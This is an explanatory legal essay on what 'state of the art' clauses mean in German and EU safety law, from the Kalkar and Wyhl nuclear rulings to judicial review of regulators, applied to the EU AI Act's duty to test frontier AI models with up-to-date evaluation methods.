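# What "state of the art" means in technology safety law, and what it requires of frontier AI testing

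## Why safety laws refer to the state of the art

A state-of-the-art clause is a legal provision that bases a duty on the current level of technology or knowledge instead of a fixed technical requirement. European safety law contains such clauses for nuclear reactors, factories, machinery and medical devices, and since August 2025 one has governed how companies test the most capable AI models. According to DVGW, the German technical association for gas and water, the Prussian General Land Law used the same technique in 1794, when its chapter on crimes and their punishment required people to observe the recognised rules of building.

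Safety laws refer to the state of the art partly because technical requirements written into a statute can become outdated. If a statute sets a minimum wall thickness for a pressure vessel, the figure reflects what engineers knew when the law was enacted. If they later learn that a thinner wall of better steel is safer, or that the old thickness was never enough, the statute still requires the old figure until parliament amends it. The German Federal Ministry of Justice also objects that technical rules would load a statute with specialist detail. Its manual for legislative drafters, published in the federal gazette, the Bundesanzeiger (2024), therefore advises them to refer to technical rules through general clauses such as "state of the art".

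### Static and dynamic references

Citing a technical standard is a middle course between writing a number into the statute and using a general clause. A standard is a document that companies, consumers, workers and public authorities agree on within a private standards organisation. Compliance is voluntary unless a law makes it binding.

A static reference cites one edition of such a document. The German Sewage Sludge Ordinance, for instance, allows an authority to demand that certain testing laboratories prove their accreditation under the August 2005 edition of a standard for laboratories. If the standards body revises the standard, the ordinance still refers to the 2005 edition. Leibrock (2002), in a note for the European Commission on ways of citing standards in legislation, saw legal certainty as the main advantage of this method. The legislature picks exactly the technical solution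 it wants, and the company can look it up. The drawback, as with the wall thickness, is that someone must amend the law to keep it current. An EU directive of 1979 on electrical equipment for explosive atmospheres cited a standard of March 1977, and the legislature had to provide a special committee procedure so that the Commission could update the list without reopening the whole directive. This made amendments quicker but did not remove the need for them.

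A dynamic reference points to whichever version of a standard is current, so the law doesn't need to be amended when the standard changes. In January 2001, for example, the Commission prescribed two European standards for measuring PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in petroleum products and used oils, and added that later versions would also apply. Leibrock noted that if a standards body replaces a standard instead of revising it, nobody can be sure what the old citation refers to. Leibrock also saw a constitutional problem, because the people who revise the standard also revise the law. For this reason, the German ministry treats dynamic references to private standards as generally impermissible. Private standard-setters have no democratic mandate, and the legislature can neither foresee nor steer their changes. The Bundesanzeiger manual allows exceptions only where the state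 controls the private rules, their content is largely settled and the scope of the reference is clearly limited.

A state-of-the-art clause is more dynamic still, since it need not mention any document. It refers to a level of technology, which changes whether or not a committee has written it down. Published standards are useful evidence of that level but do not define it. KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, cites a 1998 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice held that German national standards may reflect accepted good practice or may lag behind it. A manufacturer who has followed a published standard exactly may therefore still not meet the clause.

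### Undefined legal terms and their price

German lawyers call "state of the art" an undefined legal term (*unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff*). The legislature enacts such a term without defining it precisely, and authorities and courts decide what it means case by case. Another example is "reliability" as a condition for holding a licence.

When a safety law refers to the state of the art, agencies and courts must work out what the law requires. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), its decision on the licensing of a fast breeder reactor, that they must make up the "regulatory deficit" left by the legislature. The court accepted this because it thought rigid rules would set safety back. It considered some legal uncertainty tolerable where the alternative was an impractical rule or no rule at all.

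The companies bear much of that uncertainty. Leibrock thought the only advantage of a bare reference to the state of the art was that the legislature need not amend the law. Leibrock considered this outweighed by the disadvantages, which were that a manufacturer cannot know which standard corresponds to the state of the art and that the legislature hands its work to organisations it does not control. This assumes that "state of the art" means the latest published standards. The German courts treat a standard only as evidence, which partly answers the objection about handing power to standards bodies. But it also makes manufacturers less certain of what the law requires, because meeting even the right standard may not be enough.

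Inconsistent drafting adds to the problem. DVGW reports that legal writers have counted about forty different wordings of these clauses in German legislation. The variety may matter less than that number suggests, because *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion written for the Swiss environment office (BAFU), compared the law of the EU, Switzerland, Germany and Austria and sorted the clauses into three basic types, according to how widely the required technique is already used.

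Legislatures can also restore some certainty by adding a presumption. The statute keeps its general clause but adds that anyone who follows a particular set of technical rules is presumed to satisfy it, unless someone proves otherwise. German law presumes, for example, that gas installations meet the recognised rules of technology if they comply with the DVGW's technical rules. A company may still choose another method, but in a dispute it must prove that its method also satisfies the clause. The German ministry warns that a direct presumption gives the private body that writes the rules considerable power over how people fulfil the law. EU product legislation attaches a similar presumption to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

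### Other meanings of the phrase

"State of the art" has a different meaning in patent law. Under the European Patent Convention, it comprises everything made available to the public, by description, by use or in any other way, before the date of a patent application. Examiners use it to decide whether an invention is new, so it includes public disclosures of any quality. Even a forgotten journal article about a valve that leaked is included, though no safety authority would expect a manufacturer to install that valve.

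A method that a company uses in secret is not part of the state of the art in patent law, because the public has never had access to it. It is much less clear whether such a method can raise the standard that a safety clause sets for other companies. This matters in practice for AI, where a handful of developers know the most about testing their own models.

AI researchers use "state of the art" in a third sense, to mean the best result so far on some test. Readers who have this sense in mind may misread the AI Act, whose evaluation clause applies the phrase to testing methods. A company may have the most capable model and still test it with outdated methods.

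### The evaluation clause and the people it concerns

The evaluation clause in Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires certain companies to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

The clause covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, can competently perform many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. According to the Act's recitals (collected in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The duties in Article 55 apply at the level of the model.

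Systemic risk is the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It can harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm can spread through the many products that depend on one model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the main criterion for classifying a model as posing such a risk is "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act therefore contains both kinds of rule. The comparison with the most advanced models changes as the field advances, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until someone changes it, and more models will pass it as developers'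 computing budgets grow.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market. The European Commission says only a small number of providers have models in this class, and its AI Office supervises them. The duty to evaluate has applied since August 2025, but the office has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*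 by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

The wording matters because of these powers. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, the most capable models of the day, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the institute has no statutory mandate, sees only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot require changes based on its findings. In the EU, unlike in Britain, a provider risks a fine for testing below the state of the art, so it has to work out beforehand what the phrase requires.

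For now it has limited help. Until a harmonised standard is published, the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Following the standard will then give them a presumption of conformity, as in product law. How much testing is enough remains unsettled. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), regulators have no established method for deciding when it is proportionate to require a given evaluation. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that providers still decide, partly by their own criteria, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The same "regulatory deficit" exists here, but the regulated companies have been the first to fill it.

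### What a model evaluation is

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the voluntary code's chapter for models with systemic risk, uses "model evaluations" to mean a range of methods for assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life. These methods differ considerably in what they can show.

The simplest test is a question set, often called a benchmark. Testers give the model a fixed list of questions, for example about laboratory work with viruses, and compare its answers with a key. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they mostly measure knowledge. A model that can answer questions about computer intrusion may not be able to break into a computer. Testers use agent tasks to measure that ability. They give the model tools, such as a command line on a test computer, set it a goal that takes many steps to reach, and record how far it gets.

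In adversarial testing, or red teaming, the tester acts as a hostile user and looks for instructions that get past the safeguards. The result is usually a list of weaknesses rather than a score. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps the people who use it. Researchers give one group of participants access to the model and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how well each group does at the same task. Such studies come closest to answering whether the model would make a dangerous person more dangerous, which is the question that worries regulators. They are also slow, and they need enough participants to tell a real difference between the groups from chance.

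All of these methods depend on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities during a test. Testers may supply better tools, allow extra computing time or fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples. Without this work, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well existing benchmarks match the code, distinguishes a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its affordances, which arise from the interaction of model, interface and user. Two competent teams can test the same model with different tools and report different results. A duty to use state-of-the-art tools must therefore cover elicitation as well as the test questions.

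### Three German levels and two questions

German law defines such clauses in more detail than the AI Act does, distinguishing three levels. The lowest, the recognised rules of technology, covers methods that most practitioners accept and that have proved themselves in practice. The middle level, the state of the art in the German sense (*Stand der Technik*), covers advanced methods whose practical suitability is assured, even if most practitioners have not yet accepted them. The highest, the state of science and technology, requires whatever the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. The ministry's manual tells drafters to choose a level based on how dangerous the subject is and how well engineers can control it.

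*Stand der Technik* is usually translated as "state of the art", but the shared phrase is weak evidence that the AI Act belongs on the middle level. EU legislation has its own history of using the phrase, and KAN points out that the EU's product safety laws use it without defining it. This leaves open which of the three levels the evaluation clause most resembles in substance, and what the answer would change for the companies that test frontier models and the office that checks their work.

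The legal standard affects when a provider must adopt a new method, such as an elicitation technique that two laboratories have used successfully but the rest of the field has not yet tried. Under the recognised rules of technology, the provider could ignore the technique until most practitioners had adopted it. Under the middle level, the provider would have to adopt it if those two successes were enough to show that it works in practice. Under the state of science and technology, the provider might have had to use it before either laboratory reported a success, if there was already scientific evidence that the older tests were missing something dangerous.

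## The three levels of technical requirement in German law

German lawyers usually take their definitions of the three levels from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. On 18 December 1972, the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300 at Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor, which is a type that can produce more plutonium than it burns. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit, and the local administrative court dismissed the suit.

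On appeal, the Higher Administrative Court in Münster doubted whether the Atomic Energy Act was precise enough to license a fast breeder reactor. Section 7 of the Act requires, among other things, that a licence applicant has taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology requires. Because of the dangers of plutonium, the judges thought parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria for fast breeders. OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977) bases this view on the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. In August 1977 the judges referred the question to the Constitutional Court. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, the cabinet expected to wait about two years for an answer and wanted parliament to clarify the law sooner.

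Germany's Federal Constitutional Court answered within a year, on 8 August 1978, and upheld section 7. It held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear energy, and that parliament had done so in the Act, including for fast breeders. Parliament did not have to examine every consequence in advance, because Kalkar was a prototype and a decision on industrial use would not come before the 1990s. If the dangers that the Münster judges feared became probable, parliament would have to act again. To explain why "state of science and technology" was precise enough for a statute, the court compared the phrase with two less demanding ones.

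### What an authority has to establish

English readers usually know this comparison from an abridged translation, which departs from the German at two important points. *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981), a volume of lectures that opens with one by the court's president, gives much of the original wording. Wilrich's study of German case law, *Rechtsprechung zu technischen Normen und normenähnlichen Dokumenten hinsichtlich ihrer Bedeutung für Sicherheit* (2016), gives more of it.

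Under the recognised rules of technology, an agency or court only has to find out what most practitioners think. This is fairly easy, but the law then lags behind technical development.

The middle level moves the legal standard to the front of that development. An authority can no longer rely on the majority view. It has to examine the engineers' disputes and decide for itself what is technically necessary, suitable, appropriate and avoidable. In the English translation, this level "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation", which suggests only that new methods may qualify. Under the German wording, recognition and practical proof are also not enough by themselves, so a device that everyone uses and that has never failed can still fall short.

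At the highest level, the state of science and technology, what is technically feasible today does not limit what the law requires. If the latest scientific knowledge shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet achieve it, the authority may not grant the licence. The translation leaves out this consequence. The Constitutional Court took the rule from an earlier Federal Administrative Court judgment on a nuclear plant at Würgassen. The rule is easy to get wrong even in German. Wilrich cites Kalkar for the statement that the highest level means what is currently feasible, which is the reverse of what the court held.

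| | Recognised rules of technology | Middle level (*Stand der Technik*) | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must establish | What most practitioners consider right | Which advanced measures work | Which precautions science shows to be necessary |
| Who must agree | Most practitioners | No majority needed; the authority resolves disputes between experts | No majority needed; a well-tested minority finding counts |
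| Practical proof | Yes, through established use | Suitability must appear assured, through trials or successful use elsewhere | Not for the remedy, but the scientific finding behind it needs evidence |
| Lag behind knowledge | Until the trade has adopted the method | Until someone has shown that the method works | Until scientists have tested the finding |

### Recognised rules and the building trade

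The lowest level is the oldest. The German Criminal Code of 1871 punished builders who endangered others by breaking the generally recognised rules of building, and in 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court for criminal cases, defined those rules. *Technische Normen und ihre Bedeutung im Bauwesen* (Liebert, 2019) traces the definition to this origin in criminal law. Under the definition, scientists must regard a rule as correct, and the technically trained people in the trade must know it and accept it as right. This excludes principles that researchers have proved but builders have never heard of, as well as habits that all builders share but that are wrong in theory.

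The requirement of acceptance made sense for a criminal court, because it would be harsh to imprison a builder for ignoring a result that only specialists knew. The offence still exists as section 319 of the Criminal Code, quoted in IKZ's *Arbeiten nach den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik (aaRdT)*. Anyone who breaks the rules when planning, managing or carrying out building or demolition work, and so endangers another person's life or limb, faces up to five years in prison or a fine. The building codes of the German states also require builders to follow the recognised rules.

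The same level determines whether a builder has fulfilled a contract. Under the VOB/B, a widely used set of standard terms for construction work, the client need not accept work that breaks the recognised rules. Thewes and Adden (2023), in *Anerkannte Regeln der Technik*, explain that lawyers apply the same duty to building contracts based only on the Civil Code, because they see it as part of good faith between the parties. The lag that the Constitutional Court counted as a disadvantage can be useful here, because a new sealant may look excellent in its first year and fail in its tenth. A client who has not agreed to an experiment is probably better off with the old one.

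### The middle level in the Immission Control Act

The best-known statutory definition of the middle level is in section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, which governs pollution from industrial plants. It defines the state of the art as the state of development of advanced processes, facilities or methods of operation that makes the practical suitability of a protective measure appear assured. *Stand der Technik nach §3 Abs. 6 BImSchG* (2019), a sheet from Bavaria's environment agency (Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt), gives the January 2019 text.

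"Advanced" means that the authority looks to the best plants in an industry, not the average ones. The definition also covers methods of operation, so a company with modern filters can still fall short if it maintains them badly. "Appear assured" (*gesichert erscheinen lässt*) means that the authority needs good grounds for expecting the measure to work in practice, though not certainty. Measures may serve to reduce emissions into air, water and soil, keep the plant safe or ensure sound waste disposal, among other purposes. They should achieve a high level of protection for the environment as a whole, so a filter that moves a pollutant from the air into a river would do poorly against this standard.

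It is less clear how much proof makes a measure's suitability "assured". Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, accepted measures not yet established in practice if experimental trials supported them. The Ordinance on Industrial Safety, which protects workers, uses almost the same definition and requires authorities to consider, in particular, comparable processes that others have tried successfully in practice. The words "in particular" make successful use in a comparable plant the usual evidence, but probably not the only kind. A promising laboratory result with no trial under realistic conditions would hardly be enough on either view.

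An annex to the definition makes cost part of it. Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt's *Kriterien zur Bestimmung des Standes der Technik* (2019) lists the annex's criteria, which include low-waste technology, less dangerous substances and the recovery of materials. When the authority applies them, it must consider the principles of precaution and prevention, and whether a measure's cost is proportionate to what it achieves in installations of a particular type. An operator therefore cannot avoid an expensive filter by showing that its own finances are poor. But if the filter costs far too much for what it achieves in plants of that type, it is not the state of the art for any of them.

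Austrian and Swiss law share the three German types of clause, but Austria words its rule on cost differently. Under the annex to the Austrian Trade Code (JUSLINE, *Anl. 6 GewO 1994*), authorities consider costs and benefits both in general and in the individual case, which seems to leave more room for the circumstances of one plant. *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (Heselhaus, 2023), the legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, found that economic considerations count at the lower two levels in Austria, Switzerland, Germany and the EU, though some statutes mention them only implicitly. The Swiss test is in effect whether a measure is technically possible, workable in operation and economically bearable.

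### What science shows to be necessary

The highest level is the state of science and technology. Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant has taken the precaution against damage that this level requires. The authority determines what precaution is necessary according to scientific knowledge, and it must refuse the licence if the applicant has not taken that precaution, even if nobody is yet able to. Under the Immission Control Act, by contrast, the authority cannot demand a measure that nobody has got to work, because such a measure is not the state of the art.

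It therefore matters which scientific findings count. Marburger includes research from every relevant discipline and, in principle, gives an outsider's finding the same standing as the prevailing view. However, Marburger would admit only hypotheses that have survived experimental testing, because otherwise the strictest clause in safety law would rest on the least reliable knowledge and might permit more risk than the lower levels do. This argument is convincing when an applicant uses an untested theory to justify leaving out a safeguard. It is weaker when the theory predicts a danger nobody had considered, because acting on a false alarm wastes money but will not usually make a reactor less safe.

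Rudolf Lukes, a law professor, objected that the courts had reduced "science and technology" to science alone and then equated science with all human knowledge. Benda and colleagues acknowledge that human knowledge can support safety demands however strict, including some that no company could afford and no engineer could meet. Read literally, the clause might forbid nuclear power altogether.

### Residual risk

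The Constitutional Court avoided that result by accepting a residual risk. In the court's view, requiring a law to rule out every threat to life and health with absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and largely prevent the state from licensing any use of technology. Section 7 therefore permits a licence without complete certainty that an accident will never happen, but the authority must be satisfied that, by the state of science and technology, damage is "practically excluded". The court called this the standard of practical reason, a phrase it took from the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. Everyone has to bear the remaining uncertainty as part of living in an industrial society.

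The law tolerates a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater. This rule comes from police law, where a small chance of a death may justify stepping in when the same chance of a broken window would not. A police officer can judge such chances from everyday experience, but experts have to extrapolate to estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown. The court said only that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still as the type and consequences of the harm become more serious. It did not adopt a fixed ratio, such as requiring an accident that could kill 10,000 people to be 10,000 times less likely than one that could kill a single person. That ratio would follow from holding constant the experts' usual measure of risk, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

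Calculation alone cannot supply the missing figure either. Marburger asks whether danger begins at one accident in 100,000, one million or ten million years of operating a plant, and concludes that someone has to make a value judgement. Sometimes a regulation contains that judgement. In a 1980 judgment on the Stade nuclear plant, the Federal Administrative Court treated the dose limits of the Radiation Protection Ordinance as the outer limit of the required precaution, beyond which the residual risk from radiation begins.

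The boundary also moves as people learn more. The Constitutional Court said that scientific knowledge is always at "the latest state of unrefuted possible error". Benda and colleagues conclude that the constitution requires the state to improve safeguards that no longer match current knowledge, so a risk the public once had to accept may later require precautions.

Lawyers disagree about whether cost may help determine this boundary, and the Kalkar decision does not directly answer the question. Breuer distinguished between dangers, which the operator must avert at any cost, and lesser risks, for which precautions must be technically achievable and economically reasonable. Benda and colleagues consider this approach at least constitutionally defensible, provided that scientific knowledge, not cost, determines which precautions are necessary. Marburger goes further, arguing that danger and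 risk differ only in degree, with a grey area between them. Engineers can almost always make a plant a little safer by spending more, so the duty would never end if cost were ignored. In the grey area, Marburger would stop requiring safeguards once an accident is sufficiently improbable and the expense would be out of all proportion to the extra safety, with safety taking priority in cases of doubt.

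This is consistent with the court's point about feasibility if cost has a narrow role. Cost may help to decide whether a very small probability must be reduced further. Once the authority has concluded that a precaution is necessary, the applicant is not excused from it because it is expensive, or even because it is impossible.

### One valve at three levels

An invented example shows how the three levels lead to different results. A plant pumps hot liquid sodium through its pipes and has a shut-off valve that closes ten seconds after a leak. Most comparable plants have used this type of valve for twenty years without trouble. Two comparable plants have switched to a valve that closes in one second, which has worked reliably for three years. Repeated experiments have shown that a certain vibration in the pipes can jam both types, and no manufacturer has found a remedy.

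The ten-second valve satisfies the recognised rules of technology because the trade knows it, accepts it and has long experience with it. The authority can disregard the one-second valve for now because only two plants use it.

The ten-second valve does not meet the middle level. Three years of reliable service in two comparable plants should be enough to make the suitability of the faster valve appear assured, even though most operators have not yet bought one. The operator's best reply is that, for this type of plant, the faster valve costs too much relative to the harm it prevents. The authority cannot demand a jam-proof valve to deal with the vibration, because none exists, but it can demand any other proven protective measure, such as more frequent inspections.

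At the highest level, both valves may fail to meet the requirement. If the experiments show that protection against jamming is necessary, the authority must refuse the licence until the applicant can provide that protection, with a new valve or by other means. But if the vibration occurs only in conditions that are practically excluded at this site, jamming is part of the residual risk and the authority can license the plant.

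### What technical standards prove

Suppose an operator has followed a standard from DIN, the German standards institute, that describes the ten-second valve. Wilrich, who analysed 69 judgments for KAN, found that what this proves is clearest at the lowest level, the recognised rules of technology. The Federal Court of Justice and many other courts presume that DIN standards reflect those rules. In 1991, the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg attributed this presumption to how DIN produces its standards and the professional authority of the people who take part.

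The presumption affects who has to prove what. According to *Stand der Technik*, if a contractor followed the published rules, an injured party who sues must prove that the contractor still broke the recognised ones. If the contractor departed from a standard, the burden falls on the contractor instead. Marburger notes that the courts often infer fault from the breach, and that disproving this inference is almost as hard as meeting the full burden of proof. Some courts barely discuss the matter. In a 2013 criminal case about a climbing frame, a local court in Ahaus relied on the European playground standard, which required the gap between the frame's parapet and the ceiling to be at most 8.9 centimetres or more than 23. The court found a breach of the law simply because the frame did not comply.

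An opponent can rebut the presumption by showing that technology has advanced since DIN wrote the standard, or that people using the device have run into dangers the standard does not cover. The Federal Court of Justice recognised both grounds in 1994. In 1987 the same court pointed out that a newly published standard had yet to become established as a recognised rule. This follows from the Reichsgericht's definition, because the trade needs time to accept a new standard.

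A standard is weaker evidence at the middle level than at the lowest. By the time practitioners have agreed on a method and a committee has written it down, a better one may already be in use somewhere, like the one-second valve. Wilrich concludes that every reservation about standards at the lowest level applies even more strongly here. In 2013 the administrative court in Trier called standards merely an aid to interpretation, because the state of safety technology keeps changing. The European Commission gave them slightly more weight in its 2010 guide to the Machinery Directive. It treated a harmonised standard as a good indication of the state of the art on the date of publication, which leaves open how long the indication lasts.

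At the highest level, following a standard creates no comparable presumption. DIN's rules require its committees to consider the state of science and technology, but also economic conditions. A committee may therefore have known about a scientific finding and left it out because the remedy was too expensive. An applicant for a nuclear licence can cite the standard as evidence of sound engineering, but must still show that the standard covers every precaution that is necessary according to current scientific knowledge.

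German law has no separate scheme for standards from ISO, the international standards body. The courts in Wilrich's study used drafts, foreign-language standards and even explanatory notes whenever the content was helpful, and paid little attention to a document's formal status. Most did not explain why a standard was suitable evidence, and courts often cited one to support a conclusion they had already reached. The idea that standards carry different weight at the three levels is therefore a better description of how judges should reason than of how they usually do.

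### How well the levels hold apart

Mark Seibel, a German judge, has criticised courts and statutes for confusing the recognised rules of technology with the *Stand der Technik*. For example, the EU directive on electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns interference between electrical devices, says that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This combines "generally acknowledged", the requirement at the lowest level, with "state of the art", the name of the middle level. A manufacturer cannot tell from this wording whether an effective method that few others use is already mandatory.

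Marburger blamed the legislature, which kept inventing new variants such as the reference to the state of scientific knowledge in the Chemicals Act of 1980, and suspected it of using general clauses to avoid political responsibility. Heselhaus sorted the wordings into three types, but this only partly solves the problem because it mainly helps people comparing laws afterwards. A company that has to comply with an ambiguous clause still doesn't know which type a court will choose. Even knowing the type would not fully settle what the company must do, because Heselhaus also found that the same type of clause can require different things depending on what the law protects.

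The upper two levels are hard to separate for another reason. The Constitutional Court placed the middle level at the front of technical development, and Breuer placed the highest still further forward, at the front of scientific progress. An authority cannot tell from these descriptions where the middle level ends and the highest begins. Heselhaus describes the highest level as the newest technique, even before anyone has tried it in operation. On that description, the two levels differ only in how much a technique has been tested. That difference may be very small, since Marburger accepts experimental trials as proof at the middle level.

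Kalkar distinguishes the top two levels more clearly: the middle level requires evidence that a remedy works, while the highest requires evidence that a precaution is necessary, whether or not a remedy exists. IT security specialists have tried to make the boundaries more exact by scoring individual measures, but these scores cannot account for a need that no measure yet meets. Where a proven and affordable remedy exists for every known danger, the two levels will usually require the same equipment. They differ when scientists have found a danger that engineers cannot yet control. In that case, the middle level allows the plant to run with the best available protection, while the highest keeps it closed.

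## How far courts review a regulator's technical judgment

A regulator first decides whether a plant or product meets the required level, and people who disagree can challenge its decision in court. The judges may then re-examine the technical question themselves, or they may accept the regulator's answer and check only how the regulator reached it. If they check only the process, the regulator largely decides what the legal standard means in practice.

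German courts review a regulator's technical judgment in full by default. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets anyone whose rights a public authority has violated go to court. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2018), this obliges courts to review the authority's decision completely, on both the law and the facts, even where a statute depends on specialist questions. If a neighbour sues over a factory's filters, the administrative court can appoint an expert, decide for itself whether better filters work in practice, and annul the factory's permit if the authority got this wrong.

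A margin of assessment is the room a court leaves a regulator to judge a technical or scientific question. German regulators have such a margin only if a statute grants it, expressly or by clear implication, and a state-of-the-art clause does not grant one by itself. Nuclear law is the best-known area of technical safety law in which regulators have this margin.

### The Wyhl judgment

The exception goes back to plans for a nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village on the Rhine. The state of Baden-Württemberg granted a first partial licence in 1975. Two years later the administrative court in Freiburg annulled it because the design had no concrete shell to protect the surroundings if the reactor's pressure vessel burst. In 1982 the appeal court in Mannheim found the shell unnecessary and dismissed the suits. Under full review, judges decided the same technical questions as the licensing authority,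 and the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the shell.

Court review was also slow. Papier (1981), a law professor who later became president of the Constitutional Court, complained that procedures for large projects were confusingly complex and that permits took far too long to become final. In the meantime, the parties fought over interim orders. The authority would declare its permit immediately enforceable, and the objectors would ask the court to suspend it.

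In its Wyhl judgment of 19 December 1985, the Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, interpreted section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act as making the executive responsible for assessing risk. Its central holding was that judges may not replace the executive's evaluation of scientific disputes, or the resulting risk assessment, with their own. A court still cited this holding in a 2008 letter about the Biblis plant, which is quoted in a brief published by IPPNW, a physicians' organisation against nuclear war.

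This deference builds on Kalkar, which accepted an open-ended clause because such clauses let safety requirements keep pace with science. The executive can adapt its assessments as knowledge grows and answer politically for how much risk the public has to bear, neither of which a court can do very well.

In return, the authority has to investigate thoroughly. It must consider every tenable scientific view rather than simply adopt the prevailing one. It must take theoretical calculations into account, even where engineers have no practical experience of the danger, and make cautious assumptions to allow for uncertainty.

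Germany's Federal Administrative Court restated that judges check whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology on the date of its decision (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008). If it did, they intervene in its risk evaluation only if that evaluation was arbitrary. A court can therefore closely check an omission that it regards as a gap in the data, but mostly has to accept one that it regards as part of the evaluation.

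A 1986 article on the judgment, *Gestuftes Genehmigungsverfahren, Schadensvorsorge, verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolldichte* (1986), already saw its ideas influencing fields outside nuclear law.

### How guidelines came to bind the courts

Authorities usually assess risks using guidelines from a ministry or the federal government that set limit values or prescribe methods of calculation. Formally, such a guideline is an internal instruction that binds officials but not judges, so a court conducting a full review could ignore it.

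The Federal Administrative Court gave guidelines more weight in its 1978 Voerde judgment, a dispute about a coal-fired power station and the limit values in TA Luft, the federal government's technical instructions on air quality. Because the government had drawn on broad expertise when it set the values, the court treated them as an "anticipated expert opinion". In effect, experts had already given the evidence a court would otherwise have had to commission.

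As with a DIN standard, an opponent can rebut an anticipated expert opinion by showing that knowledge has advanced or that local conditions are unusual. The theory is also weak because a limit value contains a value judgement as well as a finding of fact, and value judgements are not for an expert witness to make.

The court gave a better explanation in Wyhl, where part of the case concerned a federal guideline for calculating the radiation dose that people near a plant would receive. It held that the guideline gave the statute concrete content (lawyers call such rules *normkonkretisierend*) and bound judges within the limits of the statute. It reasoned that if the executive may assess risks case by case, it may also assess them in advance for all cases. The courts later applied the same reasoning to TA Luft and to its counterpart on noise. A guideline stops binding judges once scientific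 or technical progress has made it outdated.

The European Court of Justice, however, held in 1991 that Germany could not rely on TA Luft, a government circular, to implement an EU directive on sulphur dioxide, because it was too uncertain whether people could enforce the circular in court. An ordinance avoids this problem because it binds courts directly, and it can also give effect to guidelines. For example, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's 2008 judgment explains that under the Radiation Protection Ordinance of the time, an authority could treat the precaution against accidents as sufficient if the applicant had designed the plant for the accidents specified in published guidelines.

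### Brunsbüttel and the missing aircraft

In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a storage facility for spent fuel at the Brunsbüttel nuclear power station in northern Germany. The operator could keep up to 80 casks there for 40 years. A resident living about six kilometres away sued, fearing that terrorists would crash an airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

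The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed the suit in 2007 because it thought the duty to protect the store against such attacks served only the general public. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed in 2008 and sent the case back. A neighbour can demand the required level of protection, but not a particular safeguard. To do so, the neighbour has to describe a sequence of events that exposes a gap in the protection, is too likely to count as residual risk and could have serious enough consequences.

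Before the Schleswig court ruled again, the federal court decided a very similar case that two farmers had brought over the store at Unterweser. The authority had considered the crash of a fully fuelled Boeing 747 but not of the larger Airbus A380. The federal court examined the authority's reasons for this omission one by one in *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2012).

The authority argued that it could leave out the A380 because the aircraft was not yet in service in 2003. The court answered that the licence ran for 40 years and that airlines would foreseeably fly the A380 during that time. The authority also argued that a deliberate crash was very unlikely, and one with an A380 even less likely. This was circular, because it had already decided that deliberate crashes could not be dismissed as residual risk. The authority cited the special training that A380 pilots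 need, but pilots need special training for every airliner. According to the lower court, the authority only supposed that the radiation would stay well below the limits. Leaving out the A380 could be justified only if the authority had lacked the design data for even a rough estimate, and the lower court had not established whether it had.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht also held that the lower court had misapplied the burden of proof. The authority must prove that the conditions for a licence are met, while objectors only need to make its assumptions look refutable. The lower court was therefore wrong to reject the farmers' argument about modern weapons for failing to convince it. It had also been too ready to accept the authority's plausible accounts of secret documents, since objectors cannot contest documents they have not seen.

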